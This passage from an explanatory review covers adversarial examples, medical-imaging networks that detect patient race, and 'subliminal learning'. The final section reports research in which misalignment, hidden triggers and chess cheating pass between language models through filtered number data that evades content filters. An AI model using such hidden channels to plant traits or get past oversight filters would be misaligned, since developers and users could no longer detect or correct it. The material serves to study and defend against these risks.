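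Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, using small networks that had to store 100 features in 20 hidden units. Making the features rarer leads such a network to store more of them, and the networks generally became more vulnerable as superposition increased. The one striking exception was a dip in vulnerability where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training, in turn, reduced the number of features stored per dimension.

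For ResNet18, a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second direction, because nobody can adjust superposition directly in such a network. They found that sparse autoencoders could reconstruct the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately with the same number of active dictionary entries. They interpreted this as a sign of less superposition, which is plausible, though the evidence is indirect. They also found that a strong attack raised the average number of active entries in the last stage from 126 to 351, as expected if attacks work by pushing many features at once.

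Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, controlled superposition by changing the number of dimensions available just before the output. In their small linear networks, the overlaps between features determine the best attack, which changes each input according to how far its direction points from the old class towards the new one. The predicted attacks had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those found by the usual search, where 1 means identical directions and about 0 means unrelated ones. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

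These experiments also give another reason why attacks carry over between networks. When the inputs were independent of one another, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and 5 percent of attacks carried over, compared with 98 percent when strong correlations in the data forced the networks into nearly the same arrangement. An attack can therefore carry over because the features in two networks overlap in the same way, even if the added pattern doesn't predict the target class in ordinary data. This makes Crawford and colleagues' measure harder to interpret, since shared interference would look like a shared feature.

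The evidence from realistic classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10. An attack that made a network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. When the networks represented the ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89, but those networks labelled only 58.7 percent of normal photographs correctly. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent but the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary. How much of the problem it causes in ordinary classifiers is still unclear.

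The interference and features explanations could both be true. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from wrongly labelled attacks because those attacks contain combinations of signals that are useful on ordinary photographs. If so, an alteration that looks like noise could be a mixture of many features that people could name individually.

### Can people see what the network sees?

People may be able to recognize more of these patterns than the usual examples suggest. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 200 people 48 abstract images that a classifier had labelled as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each image, participants guessed which of two labels the classifier had assigned, its actual label or a random one. They were right 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and 98 percent of participants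 did better than chance.

The task became harder when the alternative was the classifier's second choice, such as "pretzel" for the bagel image. People then tended to prefer the first choice for 71 percent of the images, down from 94 percent. Zhou and Firestone also tested eight pictures that look like television static, and people matched each one with the machine's label more often than chance. People did the same for 73 percent of the altered handwritten digits.

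Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, argue that much of this agreement is educated guessing from superficial cues such as colour. They found that agreement varied widely from person to person and image to image, and that it fell to nearly chance when they controlled the choice of images and alternative labels. Many of Zhou and Firestone's pictures were also easy to tell from normal photographs, and some of the altered digits had up to 14 percent of their pixels changed. Their study shows that people can sometimes guess a machine's answer, but it provides little evidence about faint changes to photographs.

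*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested fainter changes. In the first experiment, 38 people briefly saw altered photographs and chose between the true class and the class the attack was aiming for. The control pictures contained the same alterations turned upside down, which largely removes their effect on networks. People's error rate was about 4 to 9 percentage points higher on the real attacks than on the controls, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d). However, the changes were still fairly large, at up to 32 steps, and may simply have hidden parts of the object.

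Three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, avoided that problem. Participants had unlimited time to compare two altered versions of the same photograph, with changes of 2 to 16 steps. In one experiment, for example, they might pick the more clock-like of two versions of a photograph that showed neither an elephant nor a clock, one altered towards each. The alterations shifted choices by about 3 to 5 percentage points in one experiment and 5 to 7 in the other two, in the direction the networks predicted. Partial eta squared, which compares the variation due to an effect with the unexplained variation, was between 0.25 and 0.29. The bias is therefore quite consistent across people, though it is small in any one choice. If people picked the predicted picture 56 percent of the time, it would take about 270 independent answers to distinguish that result from chance at the usual 5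 percent level.

The patterns could also be pieces of things that people recognise. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggest that a fragile feature may respond to the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust one responds to the whole dog. They trained networks on attacks with fixed targets, where only the fragile features point to the correct class, and tested them on pictures filtered to keep only robust features. On nine kinds of animal, accuracy was 21.8 to 24.4 percent, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. On CIFAR-10 it was 11.1 to 14.3 percent, barely above chance. The test is less convincing because Crawford and colleagues found that filtered pictures still contain fragile features.

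### Patterns that are useful but misleading

Even if a pattern reliably predicts a label, it may not be a property of the object in the photograph. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) connects this to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about learning from experience. In the puzzle, "grue" means green before some future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. Yet people expect only the first to hold in future. Goodman asked why some predicates suit such predictions, and concluded rather pessimistically that people favour "green" because they have always used it.

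W. V. Quine argued that evolution shaped people to notice properties that helped their ancestors survive. As Buckner points out, this gives people some reason to trust the properties they notice, but it doesn't show that the properties they miss are unreliable. Some birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real differences in plumage that are invisible to humans. A network might also detect real differences that humans can't see.

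Buckner warns against concluding that every useful pattern is real in this sense. Some are artefacts, created by the process of observation or analysis. A lens flare helps locate the light source in a photograph, but nothing in the scene has the flare's shape. While cycling in Germany, Buckner used to get a migraine aura in one forest on sunny days. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest, but it was not a property of the forest.

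Buckner suggests looking for the same pattern with many different methods and checking whether changing the pattern would change anything else in the world. Li and colleagues' comparison of training methods is close to the first test, and the non-robust features do poorly on it. Even an artefact may be worth using, depending on the purpose, but it may stop working when the process that produces it changes. For example, someone who locates lights by their lens flares will have trouble after switching to a better lens.

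### What this means for an overseer

If an error comes from a bug in one set of weights, an overseer can often expose it by cropping or flipping the picture, or by running it through a second network trained from a different random start. Neither check requires anyone to describe the pattern. But agreement between similar networks is poor evidence that an answer is right, because about half of the standard attacks in Nakkiran's test produced the same wrong label in a new network. If Li and colleagues are right, a network trained by a different method provides a better check, though their results don't rule out an attack designed to fool both networks.

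If the cause is interference, an overseer has to measure the overlaps, which is easiest in the last layer, where each class has a known direction. In earlier layers, someone must first find the features, and the tools for finding them miss some. Giving the network more room might help, but that means using a larger network for work that superposition lets a smaller one do.

If the patterns are useful features of the data, inspecting the training set may not help either. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target experiment also works in reverse. An attacker could alter every training photograph imperceptibly and leave all the labels correct. Someone checking the photographs by eye would find nothing wrong, but a network trained on them would learn to give the wrong labels to normal photographs. From the original results, Nakkiran infers that the network would give the attacker's chosen wrong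 label 43.7 percent of the time.

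## Do models use unnamed features on ordinary data, with no attacker?

Medical scans provide the best-documented case of networks using features that people miss in unaltered images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict from a scan alone whether a patient had identified as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believed that this was almost impossible and that a patient's race didn't affect how to read a scan.

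The networks did it very well. Gichoya and colleagues measured this with the AUC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". A network gives each scan a score for, say, "Black", and someone has to choose a threshold above which the score counts as a yes. A lower threshold catches more of the Black patients but also mislabels more of the others. The curve plots the first rate against the second for every possible threshold, and the area under it works out as

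AUC = P(*s*₁ > *s*₀) + ½ P(*s*₁ = *s*₀)

where *s*₁ is the score of a randomly chosen scan from the group and *s*₀ the score of a randomly chosen scan from outside it. In other words, it is the chance that the network ranks such a pair correctly, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

On chest X-rays, a standard network scored 0.97 to 0.99 on new patients from the dataset it was trained on, and 0.91 to 0.98 on X-rays from other hospitals. For chest CT scans, the scores were 0.96 on the original dataset and 0.87 to 0.90 elsewhere. The score on mammograms was 0.81. An earlier study by Jabbour and colleagues reached only 0.66 on a much smaller set of 1,296 chest X-rays. Gichoya and colleagues suspect this lower score was a side effect of how that network was trained.

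### The explanations that failed

The natural guess is that the networks were picking up something doctors already know about, such as body size or a disease that is more common in one group. Gichoya and colleagues checked this by predicting race from the known factors without the image:

| Information used to predict race | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.52–0.61 |
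| Breast density | 0.54 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| The mammogram itself | 0.81 |
| The chest X-ray itself | above 0.95 |

The gap between the combined factors and the X-ray is larger than it looks from the AUCs. If the scores in each group followed bell curves of equal width, the two group averages would be about 0.5 standard deviations apart at an AUC of 0.65 and 2.3 standard deviations apart at 0.95.

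The image networks also identified race accurately in tests meant to rule out known factors. Among patients of similar body-mass index, their AUC was 0.92 to 0.99, and on X-rays with no sign of disease they scored about as well as on the rest. Black patients have denser bones on average, so Gichoya and colleagues clipped the brightest parts of the images, where bone shows up. The AUC for Black patients stayed at about 0.95, though the researchers could not check that all the bone was gone.

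However, one network, trained on X-rays chosen so that every group had the same mix of diseases, scored only 0.75. Disease may matter more than the labels suggest, or the selection may have left too few images to train on.

A more general weakness of this kind of argument is that each test rules out a factor only as it was measured. Body-mass index is a single number, and an X-ray shows the shape of a chest in far more detail. Body shape could therefore predict race well even if body-mass index predicts it poorly.

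### Looking for the signal in the image

Gichoya and colleagues then filtered the X-rays to look for where in the image the signal was. A low-pass filter keeps the broad areas of light and dark and removes fine detail, and a high-pass filter does the reverse. Networks trained on low-pass images did well until the images were badly degraded, while networks trained on high-pass images still did well when no recognisable structure was left and the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

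Shrinking the images did not remove the signal either. The AUC stayed above 0.95 at 160 by 160 pixels, and the networks still beat chance at 4 by 4. An image that small cannot hold fine texture, and strong high-pass filtering removes broad shading, so there must be at least two separate cues.

Cropping gave a similar result. Gichoya and colleagues divided each X-ray into nine parts, and removing any one of them made little difference. In most cases, a single part alone worked nearly as well as the whole image. They also used saliency maps, which highlight the regions that most affect a network's output. When they covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but remained at 0.67 or higher.

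The behaviour is legible, since anyone can understand the prediction "this patient identifies as Black", but the feature behind it has no description. It is also unclear which kind of illegible feature this is. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, point out that radiologists may be unable to do the task or may just never have trained for it. If training would help, the feature is merely unnamed. Networks can also predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which raises the same question.

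### Beer, beans and X-ray machines

The signal might come from how the image was taken rather than from the patient's body. Gichoya and colleagues thought this unlikely, because their networks still worked when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, considered whether the signal lies in the grey levels of the pixels and has little to do with anatomy. Lotter (2024), in *Nature Communications*, found that image acquisition settings explain part of the signal. This is compatible with what Gichoya and colleagues found, since staff can use different settings on the same machine for different patients.

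In *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to tell from knee X-rays which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. They deliberately chose an implausible task, since nobody expects avoiding beans to change the knee. Using over 25,000 X-rays (Medical Economics, 2024), the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer (Medical Independent, 2025).

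A network could get such a number by recognising only where an X-ray was taken. Suppose two clinics contribute equally many patients, and 70 percent of patients at the first avoid beer but only 30 percent at the second. A network that recognises only the first clinic's X-ray machine will rank a random abstainer above a random drinker 49 percent of the time and tie them 42 percent of the time. Counting each tie as half, its AUC for beer is 0.70. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year in which an X-ray was taken.

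The label on a network's output is therefore a poor guide to what the network responds to. In the example, the label is "avoids beer", but the feature is the look of a particular machine. Likewise, an AUC of 0.97 for race shows only that something in the images correlates with self-reported race in those hospitals. It could be anatomy or how the X-ray department took the images, and quite possibly some of each.

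Some unnamed features are useful, though. Glocker and colleagues cite work in which a network used knee X-rays to predict how much pain patients felt, and helped account for previously unexplained racial differences in pain. An overseer who rejected every unnamed feature would have lost this one.

### Does a network that looks for disease use race?

Hospitals may well use a network that looks for disease, and such a network might also learn to detect race and use it in its diagnoses. Race would then be a shortcut that might fail at other hospitals.

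Gichoya and colleagues tested whether a network trained to detect disease might use race. They froze everything except its last layer and trained a new last layer to predict race from the same activations. The new layer could predict race, and they concluded that disease networks are at risk of using it. Glocker and colleagues accept that the activations contain this information, but argue that this does not show that the network uses it.

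For example, suppose the activations are just two numbers, *h*₁ and *h*₂. The network calculates its disease score as *h*₁ + *h*₂, and the difference *h*₁ − *h*₂ reveals race. Both quantities depend on both numbers, but if *h*₁ goes up by 1 and *h*₂ goes down by 1, the difference increases by 2 and the disease score does not change. In general, if the disease score is *w·h*, moving the activations by *t* along a direction *u* changes the score by *t*(*w·u*), which is zero when *u* is perpendicular to *w*.

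Glocker and colleagues then ran the same test on networks that could not have learned anything about race from medical images. They used CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford. The new last layer identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.78 using activations from a disease network, 0.78 using activations from a network trained only on ordinary photographs, and 0.67 using activations from an untrained network with random weights. A positive result on this test is therefore almost no evidence of what the network learned from training on disease.

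The researchers then looked at the directions in which the activations varied most. In the disease network, the main direction separated healthy patients from ill ones and showed no obvious pattern by race. They also trained a network to predict disease, sex and race together. Its first direction mainly reflected sex, its second disease, and its third and fourth race, which is roughly the perpendicular arrangement in the example. Explicitly teaching the network to predict race did not improve its detection of disease.

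That is reassuring but not conclusive. Statistical tests still found a link between race and the network's score for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), and Glocker and colleagues warn that their method can miss weak connections.

The results were worse for a large general-purpose network that was trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays and is meant for other developers to build on. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared patients by sex and race along the three directions that mostly captured disease. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed a significant difference, against four for the ordinary disease network. Classifiers built on the large network were 10.7 to 11.6 percent worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients than on average.

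### Which patients the networks miss

People had reason to worry about diagnosis before anyone knew whether race was involved in it. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, studied networks that can label an X-ray "no finding", meaning that they detect no disease. They defined a group's underdiagnosis rate as

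P(network says "no finding" | patient has a finding, patient belongs to the group)

This error matters most when a hospital uses the network to decide which patients a doctor sees first, because a patient wrongly labelled healthy goes to the back of the queue. On MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the error rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups.

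The groups that the networks wrongly called healthy more often were wrongly called ill less often. If the networks had simply been less accurate for these patients, both kinds of error should have increased. The pattern differed in a third collection, from a research hospital that selects its patients by illness. Men and people over 80 fared worst there, though the figure for the over-80s is based on very few images.

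Glocker and colleagues reproduced the gap with their own network. It wrongly cleared 25 percent of Black patients' X-rays that had a finding, compared with 19 percent for White patients. But the Black patients were also younger on average, and 38 percent of their X-rays had no finding, compared with 29 percent for White patients. So Glocker and colleagues drew new test sets from the same images, matching the groups in size, age and frequency of disease. The rates were then 21 percent for Black patients and 20 percent for White patients. On CheXpert, the gap disappeared.

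Matching the groups by age and disease frequency did not close the gap for pleural effusion. On CheXpert, the network detected 71 percent of cases in Black patients and 77 percent in White patients before matching, and 72 and 78 percent after, so something else is responsible. One possible cause is the labels, which software extracts from radiologists' reports. If doctors have missed a disease more often in some patients, the network learns to repeat their mistakes, and resampling cannot correct them.

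The network wrongly cleared Black patients more often among the patients a hospital actually has to treat, though the "no finding" gap may be a statistical illusion that misrepresents what the network computes. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that the disadvantage is just as real when it results from differences in how common a disease is. Lotter found that correcting for acquisition settings reduces the underdiagnosis bias, which suggests that some of it has a fairly ordinary, fixable cause.

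### Stronger encoding, larger gaps

The best evidence that the encoding matters comes from comparing many networks. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 networks on the Boston X-rays, varying the disease, the training method and the settings. For each network, they measured how well a new last layer could predict age, sex or race, and how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

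Networks that encoded a demographic attribute more strongly also had error rates that differed more between groups. The correlation was 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, 0.59 for sex and collapsed lung, and 0.82 for age and "no finding". Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use demographic shortcuts. Glocker and colleagues criticised this measure of encoding, but their criticism concerns what a single score means, so it applies less to a comparison of scores across networks. The correlation could still have another cause, since some training settings might produce networks that both encode more of everything and have more uneven error rates.

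Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcuts. One method gives extra weight in training to the group on which the network performs worst. Another trains a second network to predict the patient's group from the first network's activations, and trains the first network to make that prediction fail. Both could close gaps on patients from the same hospital with little loss of overall accuracy. In one case, the unmodified networks had missed an enlarged heart 20 percentage points more often in one age group than another.

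Networks with smaller gaps in "no finding" errors tended to have larger gaps in calibration. Calibration is how well a predicted risk of, say, 20 percent matches the share of patients given that score who have the condition.

The improvement in fairness also often didn't carry over to other hospitals, although accuracy reliably did. Yang and colleagues tested the Boston networks on X-rays from other hospitals in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. In five of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In another test, a network trained at Stanford treated men and women almost identically there, but in Boston it wrongly cleared women 3.2 percentage points more often than men.

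A hospital may have to choose a network before it can test it on its own patients. Yang and colleagues found that choosing the network that encoded the least about the patient's group led, on average, to smaller performance gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the one with the smallest gap on the original data. Encoding group information is thus a useful warning sign, even though it does not prove that any one network relies on that information.

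### Encoding, reliance and harm

Encoding group membership is not a defect in itself. *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (2023) argues that forcing networks to discard this information is likely to make them worse for everyone in some respect, without guaranteeing equal treatment. Encoding it may even help if it keeps a network from inheriting biases in the categories doctors use.

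Relying on a demographic attribute can also be legitimate. Yang and colleagues note that sex directly causes differences in breast cancer risk, so a network that ignored it would lose medically relevant information. Race is harder to judge. It may affect disease through factors such as income, and those effects vary from place to place, so a network that relies on race could be accurate in one city but not in another.

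A network can also harm patients of one race without using race. It could miss more disease in Black patients because it was trained on too few of them or because their labels were less accurate, and removing race from its activations would not help those patients.

Of the three, reliance is the hardest to check when a feature has no name. The direct test is to change only that feature in the image and see whether the diagnosis changes. This is possible when the shortcut is visible. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, mentions networks that used chest drains as a sign of a collapsed lung, and a researcher can cover up a drain. But nobody knows what to cover up to hide a patient's race. Even covering the right region may not show which feature the network relies on. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study that hid parts of medical images, found that a network can use the correct part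 of the eye for glaucoma and still rely on the wrong feature there.

Checking for harm is much easier, since anyone can compare error rates between groups without knowing what the network responds to. But they need to know each patient's group, and only two of the six X-ray collections that Yang and colleagues used record race.

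## Can text carry a trait that no reader can find in it?

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) found that one language model can pass a trait to another through text that consists only of numbers, even after the text has been filtered for objectionable content. Developers use such filters when they train one model on another's output, a practice called distillation. They rely on people being able to read every word of the text, which ought to make it easier to check than an X-ray.

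### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

The basic experiment runs as follows:

1. Give a language model a trait, usually through a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) saying that it loves owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher thousands of times to continue a short list of numbers.
3. Discard every reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
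4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without the system prompt. Fine-tuning means giving a finished model some further training.
5. Ask the student in many different ways what its favourite animal is.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Cloud and colleagues got the same effect when the teacher wrote computer code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems.

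Harmful traits can pass on in the same way. In one version, the teacher was misaligned (it tended to give harmful answers), and the student became misaligned too, even though the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* takes its title from the student's advice to a user who was fed up with their husband. In another version, Cloud and colleagues kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. Students trained on it still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not.

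Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the examples, and they put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. Neither method worked reliably. They also read many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits.

A reader could miss a signal that training picks up. Suppose the instruction to love owls makes the teacher write one number 1.1 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. A list of ten numbers will then contain it about 10.5 percent of the time instead of 9.6 percent, a difference nobody could notice. In 10,000 lists, it will appear about 1,100 times instead of 1,000, a difference of roughly three standard deviations. Training adds up evidence over all the lists, and a teacher can shift the frequencies of hundreds of numbers at once.

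The signal is therefore measurable for someone who knows what to look for. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, score each reply by its preference gap:

*G* = log P(reply | trait prompt) − average of log P(reply | neutral prompt)

Here P is the probability that a model assigns to the reply, and the average runs over several neutral prompts. The gap, averaged over the teacher's own replies, cannot be negative, and it is positive whenever the trait prompt changes what the teacher tends to write. An overseer who suspects that the trait involves owls can compute this score without reading any of the lists, but an overseer needs a trait in mind to write the trait prompt.

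Readers can still find some traits that survive a filter. In a related experiment called phantom transfer, a teacher that favors, say, the United Kingdom answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes any mention of the country. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) reports that people and language models can often identify the preference by reading those answers. In such cases the filter has failed, and a better one might fix the problem.

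### Why a shared starting point matters

The traits usually pass only between closely related models. Cloud and colleagues found that numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a student based on Qwen2.5, another company's model. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o also affected each other, probably because both were developed from the same earlier version.

A theorem by Cloud and colleagues helps explain this. If teacher and student start with the same weights, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it. Let Δ*ₜ* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, let *J* be the table showing how much each output changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs on that input differ from the student's by about *J*Δ*ₜ*. A training step that reduces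 the squared difference changes the student's weights by

Δ*ₛ* = *η* *J*ᵀ*J* Δ*ₜ*

where *η* sets the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is the same table with rows and columns swapped. To compare the directions of the two changes, one takes their inner product:

Δ*ₜ* · Δ*ₛ* = *η* ‖*J* Δ*ₜ*‖² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a squared length, so it cannot be negative, whatever the input is about.

For example, a model might have two weights, *a* and *b*, where *a* is its fondness for owls and *a* + *b* is its output on number lists. Making the teacher fonder of owls by raising *a* by 0.1 also raises its number output by 0.1. Training a student with the same original weights to match that output raises both weights by 0.05 each. The student becomes fonder of owls, although its training involved only numbers. A student with a different starting point might compute its number output as *b* − *a*. Matching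 the teacher would then lower *a*, making the student less fond of owls.

The theorem covers a single training step, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested a full training run. They added three meaningless outputs to a small network and trained it to recognise handwritten digits. They then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only those three outputs, using only images of random noise. The student recognised 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing.

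The direction of each step was almost unrelated to the direction that would improve digit recognition, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, so an observer would have learned almost nothing from any one step. But the similarity was positive on 78 percent of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this slight alignment from every step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, though the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before.

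### Where the signal is

Zur and colleagues suggested that certain numbers become entangled with certain words, so that making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues then found that traits still pass from teacher to student when training leaves out the entangled numbers. They attributed the transfer to the few positions where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the transfer disappears when training ignores those positions.

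This locates the signal but doesn't explain why learning a few numbers should change a model's favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction. The shift makes the teacher talk about owls and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it writes. The easiest way for training to reproduce the side effect is to build the same shift into the student, which makes the student favour owls too. The same shift has different side effects in another model, which would explain why traits rarely pass between different models.

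The evidence for this is good. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the trait. The researchers also tested 16 animals on a Qwen model. For four of them, adding the direction to the original model never made it name the animal, and no student acquired any of those four preferences.

### An artefact of cheap training?

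Most of these experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that takes less computation than full fine-tuning. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 3,000 by 3,000 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 9 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 48,000.

Nief and colleagues found that traits passed on best at intermediate LoRA ranks and not at all under full fine-tuning, and concluded that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. They also found that the effect depends heavily on context. One student, trained on numbers with Qwen's default system prompt in place, mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers when that prompt was present and in 12.9 percent when it was absent. The original model's rate was 8.9 percent. A tester who left out the default prompt could easily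 have missed the trait.

The artefact claim has not held up. Feng and colleagues point out that Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of the training steps) for every rank, which puts low ranks at a disadvantage. With the rate tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher with a preference for cats, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite 87 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a fully fine-tuned student. But with 500,000 different lists, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly.

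Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with a lot of freedom can memorise a small set of lists one by one. If its freedom is limited, or if there are too many lists to memorise, training favours a simple change that fits all of them, and a love of cats seems to be such a change. A developer therefore can't clear a dataset by training one test student on it, because numbers that have no effect in one set-up may have a large effect in another.

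Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, also found transfer under full fine-tuning, in a small model called Pythia-160M. They then varied what teacher and student had in common, using several versions of Pythia and of another family, OLMo. For each kind of pairing, they counted the students that gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did:

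| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
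| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are in percentage points of probability, and their median overstates the typical effect because it excludes the students that did not beat the controls. Still, far more students beat every control than would be expected by chance, so a shared starting point is not strictly necessary. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a result only for models with the same starting weights. It is still unclear what a Pythia and an OLMo model have in common that lets a preference pass between them.

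Tang and colleagues also tested whether number frequencies carry the signal. They counted how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then replaced every number in a set of ordinary lists with one drawn at random at those frequencies, which removed any pattern in the order of the numbers. The artificial lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36 percent in OLMo models.

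*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that in Cloud and colleagues' earlier experiments, by contrast, shuffling the numbers within each reply destroyed the signal. Shuffling doesn't change how often each number appears, so frequencies alone can't have carried the signal there. Tang and colleagues used small models without chat training and gave the teachers their preferences by fine-tuning, whereas the earlier work used chat models. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. The signal may well take different forms in different models, in which case a check designed for one form could miss another.

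The steering explanation also has an unresolved problem. Tang and colleagues could no longer detect a link between how well a direction steers a model and how well the trait transfers once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

### Skills, triggers and pictures

A favourite animal is a very simple trait. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tried more complicated ones:

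- **A skill the student already had in part.** They trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student on its answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 44.1 percent. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same questions, scored 26.6 percent. A variant that adjusted only part of the network reached 59.8 percent.
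- **A skill the student lacked.** The teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small network with random weights, a task that no model could have met before. It could account for 92 percent of the variation in those outputs. The student reached 38 percent, compared with 27 percent for the best straight-line formula.
- **A hidden trigger.** The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained on its number lists did so for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for prompts with male names.
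- **Cheating.** The teacher cheated at a chess game that it could win only by tampering with the program. Students trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model and at most 7.3 percent for students of other teachers.

Only the letter-counting student learned from text alone. In the other results, the student was also trained on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely next tokens, which contain much more information than the token the teacher output. When the random network's student was trained only on text, it learned the right format for an answer but nothing useful about the numbers in it. These results are therefore most relevant to developers who train on a teacher's probabilities, as many do.

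Traits also pass between text and images. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that preferences for animals and faces can be transmitted through an unrelated task that uses pictures of numbers. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained student models on number lists alone, then used the students to interpret prompts for an image generator. When the student's teacher preferred cats, the prompt "My favorite cute creature." produced cats 8.9 percentage points more often. Preferences for colours and art styles hardly showed up in the pictures.

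Amjith and colleagues could nevertheless read those preferences from the students' weights. They subtracted the original model's weights from each student's and looked at which words the difference made more likely. This identified nearly every student's trait, including traits that never appeared in the pictures, without needing the training data or a guess about the trait. It works for the same reason that subtracting the original photograph from an altered copy reveals the attacker's pattern. An overseer needs the original model, which the developer who did the fine-tuning will have.

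### Checking the student

In all these experiments, readers can't find the trait in the training data, but the student's behaviour is easy to describe. It names owls, answers in French or cheats at chess. Asking the student the right question will reveal the trait almost at once, while reading more of the data won't help much.

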